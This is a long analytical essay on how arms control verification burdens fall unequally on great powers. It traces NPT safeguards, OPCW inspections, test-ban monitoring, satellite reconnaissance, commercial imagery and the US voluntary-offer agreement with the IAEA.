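# Unequal verification burdens on great powers in arms control regimes

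## What verification requires of states and how its burdens can differ

Verification in arms control means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a state is keeping a treaty that limits or bans weapons. Governments have argued over it since the start of the nuclear age. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" against states that broke their commitments. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the commission was still debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure when its work stopped in 1949, as the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power.

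Since then, states have built working verification systems for nuclear material, chemical weapons and long-range missiles. The strongest military powers have often accepted less verification than other states, sometimes because a treaty exempts them outright, sometimes because inspectors seldom visit them, and sometimes because they can monitor other states by satellite when many of those states cannot do the same. Whether this is unfair or merely a consequence of who owns the weapons depends a good deal on the burden in question.

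### Who does the checking

Two countries can verify each other's compliance with a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did so under their missile treaties from the late 1980s, using their own inspectors and a joint commission to settle disputes. When a treaty has many parties, an international body usually does the verification.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspection and surveillance, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Much of this work serves the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), in which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities.

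The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers only the treaty that created it, the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention entered into force in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. All member states sit in a conference, 41 sit on an Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. In the foreword to a 2007 United Nations report, the Secretary-General called the convention's verification arrangements the most far-reaching ever made for a disarmament agreement. The OPCW oversees all of its treaty, whereas the IAEA handles only safeguards under the NPT, whose parties deal with many other matters at their own review meetings.

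The two methods can overlap. If two states with chemical weapons inspect each other under their own agreement, the OPCW's Executive Council can limit the organisation's role to what that agreement doesn't cover. It can do this only if the agreement's terms are consistent with the convention, the agreement gives enough assurance of compliance, and the two states keep the OPCW fully informed.

### From declaration to response

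UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, divides verification into monitoring, technical analysis and a judgement on compliance. In treaties with inspectors, a declaration normally comes before this work and a response after it, so the full sequence is declaration, monitoring, inspection, assessment and response.

In a declaration, a state lists what it holds. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare every chemical weapons production facility it has had at any time since 1 January 1946. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements. Under such an agreement, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, a state reports the type and quantity of its nuclear material. The IAEA must then establish that the report is correct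 and complete. Completeness is harder to establish, because an inspector can count the drums on a list but needs other information to find a plant that nobody listed.

Monitoring continues between visits, using seals, cameras and instruments on site or satellites overhead. Inspection sends people to the site to count, measure and take samples. UNIDIR calls on-site work the most intrusive component of verification, and this work depends on inspectors having access. The IAEA stopped all its field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there. By June, inspectors had returned to only one declared nuclear facility, the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

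Assessment turns the evidence into a finding. For 2024, the IAEA could reach no finding on three non-nuclear-weapon states that had not yet brought their comprehensive safeguards agreements into force. Even good access cannot provide certainty, so Mayhew and colleagues refer to "sufficient confidence", a standard they regard as political. The confidence required depends on the stakes. In their view, failing to detect a tenth of a stockpile of 4,000 warheads matters far less than failing to detect a tenth of a stockpile of 100, and once all other nuclear weapons have been eliminated, one or two hidden ones could have strategic consequences.

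At the response stage, governments take over from inspectors. The OPCW's Executive Council can ask a state to correct a problem within a set time. If the state fails to do so, the conference can suspend its rights under the convention, and in grave cases the conference takes the issue to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The IAEA's Board of Governors, drawn from its member states, adopted a resolution on Iran on 10 June 2026 that backed the agency's efforts to resolve "long outstanding safeguards issues" (IAEA, 2026). Power already affects this stage, because the five permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto, are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed.

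### Routine inspection, challenge inspection and managed access

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site, such as a chemical plant, and implies no suspicion. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection from the OPCW if it suspects another party of a violation. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the two as complements because routine inspections cover declared facilities and challenge inspections can also cover undeclared ones.

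Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accused of a violation can get as little as 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. According to the OPCW (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025.

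Inspections are difficult partly because they can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A team that visits an air base to look for nerve agent may also learn what radar the base uses. A chemical sample can reveal a commercial recipe as easily as a banned substance. Declarations carry a similar risk. Mayhew and colleagues observe that detailed, current data on missiles help both the verifier and anyone who wants to target the missiles. The secrets in civil nuclear plants are mostly commercial, which probably explains why states agreed to safeguards there long before they let foreign inspectors near their missiles.

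The usual compromise is managed access, a set of rules that lets an inspected state protect secrets while still showing compliance. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the annex to the convention that contains the rules for challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products. It may also ask inspectors to choose a given number or percentage of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them. Because the inspectors choose, the host cannot be sure that they will skip a particular building.

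In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host still decides how much to reveal. The annex gives it the right to protect national security and forbids it to use that right to conceal a violation, but a cheating host could invoke the same clause as an honest one. The inspectors must assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, so there would at least be a record if a host hid too much.

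### Five kinds of unequal burden

States can differ in whether they must accept verification at all, whether they may exclude sites or refuse a visit, how often inspectors come, whether they can detect cheating by their own means, how much verification costs them, and how much it exposes their secrets. A state may do well on one of these and badly on another.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, is the clearest example of unequal verification duties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Article III requires every other party to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon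 states have no such obligation under the article, but they let the IAEA into some civil facilities under voluntary-offer agreements.

Other states accept a duty but keep the power to limit it. The Additional Protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement by expanding what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. According to the IAEA, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that signs the protocol must accept the whole model text, while a nuclear-weapon state may choose which measures to accept. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds.

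The number of facilities a state legally opens to inspection does not determine how often inspectors visit. Under a voluntary-offer agreement, the IAEA applies safeguards only at facilities it selects from those the state offers, so a government can offer many plants and still receive few inspectors. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

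States also differ in their ability to monitor others without their cooperation. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water provided for no inspectors. Its parties relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence systems. A party that had none depended on what better-equipped governments chose to tell it.

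The cost and exposure of verification fall mainly on states that have something to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that declared chemical weapons when it joined pays for the verification of their storage and destruction unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. An exception could help the largest possessors. If two of them verify each other, the OPCW's remaining checks are funded from the budget that all members share. The United States and Russia were free to write their own terms for nuclear missiles. They chose not to extend the START I treaty in 2009, mainly because of the cost of its verification, and negotiated a successor with less burdensome procedures. Few states under IAEA safeguards have had the option of negotiating their own terms.

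### Equal rules and equal burdens

Identical rules can produce very different workloads. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same duties, but just over 80 of the 191 parties had industrial sites open to inspection, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). All 3,000 industry inspections that the OPCW had completed by then took place in those states. Even fewer states had chemical weapons. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, counts 97 chemical weapons production facilities in 14 states, and 2,053 OPCW inspections at destruction sites. It would be odd to call this discrimination, since a country with no chemical industry has no industrial sites to inspect.

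Rules can also build in such differences. The IAEA offers a "small quantities protocol", which suspends many safeguards provisions for states with little or no nuclear material. The agency says it can no longer draw conclusions about states that still use the original version, because that version gives it too little information. The IAEA may also move to a tailored, less burdensome set of checks once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It had reached that conclusion for 69 states by June 2017.

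The 16 verification principles that the UN Disarmament Commission agreed on in 1988, reprinted by UNIDIR, do not require equal numbers of inspections. Under them, all states have equal rights to take part in verifying the agreements they have joined, and verification should operate without discrimination. But an adequate regime must also cover all relevant weapons, facilities and activities, so states that have more of them will face more inspections. A reasonable test of fairness is whether another state with the same weapons, facilities and activities would face the same checks.

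The convention's routine inspections pass that test, at least on paper, but NPT safeguards do not. The treaty obliges Japan to accept safeguards on a plant that enriches uranium for power stations, whereas the United States only offers to accept them on an identical plant. A serious defence of this arrangement is that Article III safeguards exist to detect the diversion of material into nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states never promised to do without such weapons, so inspecting their civil plants could not show that they had kept such a promise. The defence weakens once these states do make promises, for instance to reduce their arsenals. Mayhew and colleagues report that workshop participants from non-nuclear-weapon states objected to having to take nuclear-armed states' compliance on trust when those states verify only one another.

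Equal rules may also burden states unequally for reasons unrelated to the banned weapon. A state with dozens of secret military sites risks more from a challenge inspection than a state with none, even if both are complying. The right to request an inspection, however, favors states with better intelligence. A request must include the information behind the suspicion and locate the site as precisely as possible, giving latitude and longitude to the nearest second if the requesting state has them. A government with reconnaissance satellites can supply all this itself, while one without them may need an ally's help to make much use of the same right. Public satellite images and other open sources have narrowed the gap, but UNIDIR cautions that neither open-source nor intelligence data are consistently available to all states.

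## Satellites and remote monitoring as a great-power capability, 1946 to today

In 1946 no state could watch another from space, so checking a ban on atomic weapons meant sending inspectors. On 14 June the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN commission on atomic energy. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987), a book-length case for international surveillance, summarises its terms. An International Atomic Development Authority would run the production and distribution of atomic materials worldwide and could inspect any atomic facility freely. No government could veto a decision about a violation. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once this system was in place.

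Within a week, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing Baruch's sequence. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months, with little provision for checking. Each plan favored the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have entered Soviet mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could establish what the Soviet Union was building.

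The Soviet refusal was less absolute than it looked in public. According to documents from Stalin's papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Better terms would probably not have produced a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposals failed in the Security Council.

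### Three inspections or seven

The next serious attempt at international inspection concerned nuclear tests. In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But a small underground test could look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious events. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the standard American figure of 20 visits a year was based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year.

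The Soviet Union usually offered three inspections. It withdrew that offer in late 1961, then returned to two or three in December 1962, when Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already a cut from the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty. Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter. By February 1963, Washington had come down to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

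Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the figures of three and seven inspections a year were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose 100 unidentified events occurred in a year, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Seven visits would have had about a 53 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about 27 per cent. If only one event was a test, the chances fall to 7 and 3 per cent. Choosing the most suspicious events would have improved these odds, but no number between three and seven separated a safe treaty from an unsafe one.

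Khrushchev objected to the visits themselves. He often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the American records. Kennedy's letter offered any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site, an early form of managed access. This did not help much, because the Soviet government had a weakness to hide. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev's memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors would have found the country "in a relatively weak position".

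When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the negotiators turned to a narrower treaty. In March, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* had reported that American officials believed that they could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans from outside Soviet borders, but that a country could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspection. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests, which became routine.

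Other states had little say in this bargain. When India proposed an uninspected ban on all tests in 1961, the Kennedy administration answered that the proper route was "a treaty among the countries that can test nuclear devices". The 1963 treaty was open to all states, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* counts 116 signatories. Most of them gave up a kind of test they had never carried out. France and China, which wanted to test in the atmosphere, did not sign.

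### How SALT I replaced inspectors with satellites

By then, satellites were making some kinds of inspection unnecessary. In 1955 Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Khrushchev called it a "bald espionage plot", and Soviet diplomats later tried to have the UN condemn reconnaissance satellites as illegal. The campaign ended once the Soviet Union had satellites too. Dorn notes that Khrushchev offered in July 1963 to show the Belgian foreign minister satellite photographs, and that a Soviet delegate's UN speech that September omitted the usual complaint about reconnaissance satellites.

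Nixon and Brezhnev turned this tacit acceptance into law on 26 May 1972, when they signed the two SALT I agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and the five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, describes intensive research beforehand into how to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

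Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021), required each party to check compliance by national technical means, used consistently with international law. Each promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction, assembly or overhaul practices, which left room for argument about roofs and covers. The American delegation stated separately that it attached particular importance to Article V where submarines were being fitted out or berthed. A Standing Consultative Commission would deal with such disputes.

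The negotiators limited things that satellites could count. A missile silo is large, fixed and slow to build, and a ballistic missile submarine has to be assembled in a shipyard. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers at existing levels, 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It allowed up to 710 launchers on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones. The parties also agreed that modernisation could enlarge a silo by no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

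Mobile missiles were much harder to count. The United States wanted to ban them for that reason, the Soviet Union refused, and the agreement left them out. Satellites also could not see how many warheads a missile carried inside its silo. A Defense Department history notes that SALT I limited neither warheads nor the technology that let one missile carry several, each aimed at a separate target. The United States led in both. Its negotiators accepted a lower ceiling on launchers partly because the agreement did not restrict these advantages, so the limits of remote monitoring affected even the two powers that had it unequally.

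SALT II, signed in 1979, assigned each missile a presumed number of warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the United States argued that since nobody could determine the load of a missile in a silo, each side should count it as carrying the largest number of warheads seen in tests of its type. National technical means could observe flight tests, so each side could apply the rule without inspections, though it sometimes overcounted. Confirming the actual load required on-site inspection, and the superpowers did not allow inspectors at their missile bases until the late 1980s.

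### The proposal for an international satellite agency

Article V protected satellites that two countries owned. One government told the UN Secretary-General in 1979 that the "de facto exclusion of almost all States" from observing strategic weapons was a main cause of distrust towards the states that held those weapons.

In May 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the UN General Assembly. A French government memorandum set out how the agency would grow. It would first run a centre to process images supplied by states with satellites, then build ground stations to receive data directly from those satellites, and eventually own satellites itself. Any UN member could join.

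The plan left the great powers more control than its ambition suggests. The agency could help monitor an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed, so either Washington or Moscow could have kept it from monitoring SALT. If one state suspected another of a violation, the agency would need the suspected state's consent to investigate. The Security Council could order an inquiry without that consent, but any permanent member could veto the order.

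A group of 13 government experts then examined the idea. Their report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), found it technically feasible and lawful. Dorn gives their cost estimates in 1980 prices. The processing centre would cost about $8 million to set up and $25 million to $30 million a year to run, plus any payment for images. Ten ground stations would cost another $60 million to $80 million. A system of three satellites would cost around $1 billion, spread over several years. The experts calculated that even the full version would take well under 1 per cent of the world's annual military spending.

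Washington considered the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It had some serious reasons, including that interpreting an image often requires other intelligence, which the agency would lack, and that member states would have to agree on who could see images of whose territory. Washington also argued that the parties to an agreement could verify it best themselves, but this applied only to parties that had satellites. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director at the time, later gave a plainer explanation: "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather". By 1985 he thought the American position had been a mistake.

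The Soviet Union objected that the proposed satellite monitoring agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. It abstained alongside the United States in the General Assembly votes of 1978 and 1979. In December 1982 it voted against the resolution, while the United States abstained again. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions, but the vote could not provide the satellites or money the agency needed. The Secretary-General reported in 1983 that states would have to create the agency by treaty, and none took the lead in negotiating one.

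### A shared network for detecting nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 came closer to what France had wanted, though for seismic and other signals instead of photographs. It bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had not banned. Its International Monitoring System is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories worldwide. Seismic stations detect shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. More than 300 of the facilities are complete. A data centre in Vienna gives every signatory access to the raw data and to the bulletins of events that the centre produces, so a small state can examine the same recording of a tremor in Nevada or Xinjiang as the United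 States or China.

The treaty leaves the final judgement on an event to governments and lets them use national technical means. A state requesting an on-site inspection may rely on the common network, its own intelligence or both. The request needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council. Developing countries objected during the negotiations that this would favour states with powerful intelligence services. Without the provision, those states would still have had their intelligence, but the treaty would have lost evidence about explosions too small for the network to detect. Under the compromise, all states share the network's evidence, and those with the strongest intelligence services can add their own.

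In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. The organisation's network can reliably identify tests equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of conventional explosive or more. These events were far smaller, and the data alone could not establish their cause. Other governments could therefore confirm that the events had occurred, but had to take the rest of the American case on trust or reject it.

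An inspection might have settled the question, but the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. In all, 187 states have signed and 178 have ratified. The monitoring network operates provisionally, but states cannot yet demand an inspection, in part because three of the five nuclear-weapon states are among the nine.

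### What commercial satellites have changed

Private companies have done more than the UN to end the superpower monopoly on satellite images. Dorn records that in 1985 John McLucas, president of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, predicted that commercial organisations would soon distribute high-quality images widely. In 1999 an American company began selling images with a resolution of about one metre. The sharpest commercial images now have a resolution of around 30 centimetres, and other companies photograph most of the Earth's land every day at lower resolution. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud.

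These images let outsiders check the great powers as well as weaker states. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used them to find about 120 apparent missile silos under construction near Yumen in China. No treaty required China to declare the silos or let inspectors visit them. The same methods can find data centres and their power supplies, which matters for proposals to verify limits on AI.

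The gap has narrowed most for large objects on the surface. A commercial image can show a silo, but not whether it contains a missile or how many warheads the missile carries. SALT negotiators faced much the same limit. Government agencies can also combine images with intercepted communications and human sources, and direct their own satellites at a site whenever they choose. Buyers of commercial images depend on the seller and on the government that licenses it. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial imagery through an American government portal, which Ukraine was using in its war. A ministry that relies on purchased images has better evidence than it had in 1978, but it may lose access to it in a crisis.

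The IAEA has bought commercial satellite images since the early 2000s and uses them to plan inspections and to check sites against states' declarations. In Iran, these images have not fully replaced inspections. After the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify its stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Analysts could see vehicles moving near the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, but without access the agency could not confirm what they were doing.

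### Intelligence given to the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency has no reconnaissance satellites or spies, but under its statute, member states should give it any information they think would help. In February 1993 the United States showed the agency's Board of Governors satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites that North Korea had not declared. The agency's own sampling had revealed discrepancies in North Korea's account, and the photographs showed it where to look. It demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

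Intelligence from states has since shaped the agency's work on Iran. Its November 2011 report on possible weapons research drew on its own investigations and information from more than ten member states. After Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018, inspectors visited sites that Iran had not declared and found uranium particles. These particles gave the agency evidence that did not depend on trusting Israel.

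Intelligence that states supply to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can be wrong, or can come with restrictions that make it hard for the accused state to respond. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. In 2008, the IAEA could not give Iran copies of some of the documents behind the allegations against it because the states that held them had not allowed it. Iran called the material fabricated, but had to answer allegations that it could not fully examine.

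The IAEA can check a tip against samples, records and commercial images before acting on it, but it cannot correct for tips it never receives. A government with good intelligence chooses which suspicions to pass on and may stay silent about an ally. A country that photographed an undeclared enrichment plant in the United States or China could also send the agency its pictures, but neither state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the agency would have no breach of such an agreement to investigate.

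## The safeguards bargain of 1967 to 1989

In the mid-1960s the IAEA inspected particular plants and batches of material, not whole countries. Under the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), a state usually accepted safeguards because the agency or a foreign supplier had required them for a reactor or its fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which American and Soviet diplomats were then drafting, would extend safeguards to every peaceful nuclear activity in the states that gave up nuclear weapons, but would impose no comparable requirement on the states that kept them.

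### Why industrial states objected

West Germany, Italy and Japan had nuclear industries that expected to compete with American, British and French firms. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, which prints a State Department history with the treaty text, describes their commercial complaint. Inspections would interrupt production and might reveal trade secrets to inspectors who saw plants and records, while competitors in the weapon states would have neither problem.

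Europe had a further difficulty, according to *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2025), a declassified history that agency staff began in 1968. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, already checked civil plants in its six member states. If the IAEA inspected five of them and left out France, a nuclear-weapon state, French firms would gain an advantage. France worried about industrial espionage by East European inspectors. The obvious solution was to let Euratom do the inspections, but the Soviet Union dismissed this as inspection by allies. Japan belonged to no such regional body and considered the IAEA's existing rules too intrusive for its industry.

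Some governments wanted the nuclear-weapon states to accept the same safeguards obligation as everyone else. Sweden proposed that they gradually place their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards, and India asked for international controls on all parties. The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the negotiations rejected both proposals. Moscow refused any safeguards on Soviet territory, so the treaty would have lost one of its two sponsors if it had imposed an equal obligation. The remaining option was a voluntary offer to accept safeguards, and Washington asked London to join it in making one.

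### The offers of December 1967

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". He added that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards it was unwilling to accept itself. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

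The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the two offers were instrumental in winning over the main industrial states. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history gives them less credit, noting that the allies welcomed the offers but still could not agree on a text. On 6 December Italy rejected all three drafts of the safeguards article, and West Germany would accept only one, with political assurances. Both accounts are probably right. The offers answered the complaint about American and British competitors (Canada had already dropped its objection because it expected the offers), but they did not settle Euratom's role or bring in France.

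Some State Department officials were ready to give up compulsory safeguards to protect relations with Bonn and Rome. The arms control agency resisted, partly because inspections would reassure neighbours such as Egypt and Israel about each other. In January 1968 the Soviet Union accepted the American text, which let states conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other states", a phrase from an earlier Soviet draft. Euratom's members could therefore negotiate as a group.

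### The committee of 1970 and 1971

The treaty, which entered into force in March 1970, did not define inspectors' powers. The next month, the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee, open to all member states, to write the terms of inspection. By 5 March 1971, according to the IAEA's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), 63 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the treaty, but West Germany, Italy and Japan had not. States with large nuclear industries were withholding ratification until they saw a satisfactory safeguards agreement, which gave them considerable influence over its contents.

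In *Safeguards*, Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, counted 82 sessions and described how the industrial states used their influence to win a ceiling on routine inspection. They also confined inspectors' normal access to "strategic points", places where nuclear material is easiest to measure or watch. The IAEA would check each state's own accounts instead of keeping a second set. Ungerer thought these terms had largely removed the fear of discrimination, and he expected it to disappear entirely once the weapon states' peaceful material was adequately safeguarded too. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same collection, insisted on "complete equality of treatment". For Japan this also meant equality with Euratom's members, whose regional inspectors might spare them some IAEA visits.

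The Board approved the committee's last recommendations on 20 April 1971. The resulting model agreement, known by its document number as INFCIRC/153, remains the basis of comprehensive safeguards agreements.

### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

The IAEA model covers all peaceful nuclear material on the state's territory or anywhere else under its control. Mining and ore processing fall outside the main procedures, which begin when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

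The state sends the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies design information for each plant, covering its layout, capacity, how material moves through it and how the operator measures that material. For a new plant, this information must arrive before any nuclear material does. Inspectors can visit to check that the building matches the drawings. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can have inspectors study it on the state's premises instead of sending it to Vienna.

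The IAEA and the state then divide each plant into areas for which they can draw up a balance. The operator records everything that enters and leaves an area and periodically measures what is inside. If the books show 1,000 kilograms and the operator measures 998, the missing two kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Measurement error can explain a small difference, so the IAEA must judge whether the gap exceeds the instruments' normal error. The state reports any changes monthly and sends a full balance after each physical count.

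Inspectors examine the records, make their own measurements and take samples. They can attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and install cameras to watch a store or a fuel pond between visits. Routine inspections are capped, at 50 person-days a year for a power reactor. If the information from the state and from routine visits is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, including access to other locations. A special inspection needs the state's agreement, though the Board can demand urgent action.

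The stated objective of the model safeguards agreement is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the IAEA only later put numbers on either term. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The agency based its timeliness goals on how long it would take to convert each material into a weapon. It has aimed to detect a diversion within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

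Under paragraph 19, the Board can act against a state without proof of diversion if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been none. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly and suspend its privileges in the agency. This standard puts much of the burden of explanation on the state, which can face the same measures for missing records as for missing plutonium.

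### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

The NPT bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear explosives but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as fuelling a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the model therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a purpose. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity, confirm that it has not promised to keep that material in peaceful use, and pledge not to make explosives with it. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

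The IAEA's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting, but does not involve approving the military activity or learning classified details about it. So in principle, a state could hold highly enriched uranium for years where no inspector can measure it.

No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021, under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and one reactor holds many times the IAEA's significant quantity. Australia asked the agency in 2023 to begin negotiating a paragraph 14 arrangement. It has said it will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units and will neither enrich nor reprocess uranium for them. China objects that moving weapons-grade material from weapon states to a non-weapon state breaches the purpose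 of the NPT.

The Australian case is easier to monitor than it sounds because the reactors are sealed units, and removing the fuel would mean cutting one open and then processing the contents. The precedent is more worrying in the case of states that make their own fuel. Brazil, which enriches uranium and is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has opened talks under a similar clause in its own agreement. Iran has at times raised naval propulsion as a possible reason to enrich further. The nuclear-weapon states need no such arrangement because nothing obliges them to place their naval fuel under safeguards.

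### The American agreement, clause by clause

The United States signed its voluntary-offer agreement in November 1977, and it entered into force in December 1980. Much of the wording comes from INFCIRC/153, with a few changes that alter what the agreement can do.

The model agreement covers all peaceful nuclear material in a country, but Article 1 of the American agreement covers material in all facilities except those associated with activities of "direct national security significance to the United States". According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the US government alone decides which facilities these are. It gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA has no right to challenge omissions.

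Article 34 also lets the US government add facilities to its list or remove them at any time. If the IAEA is applying safeguards at a facility, Washington must give advance notice, except in exceptional circumstances. Article 12 lets it move material from a safeguarded facility to an unlisted one after notifying the agency, and safeguards on that material then end. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, safeguards normally follow the material until it is consumed, becomes practically irrecoverable or leaves the country. Apart from paragraph 14, the state has no general right to withdraw it from safeguards.

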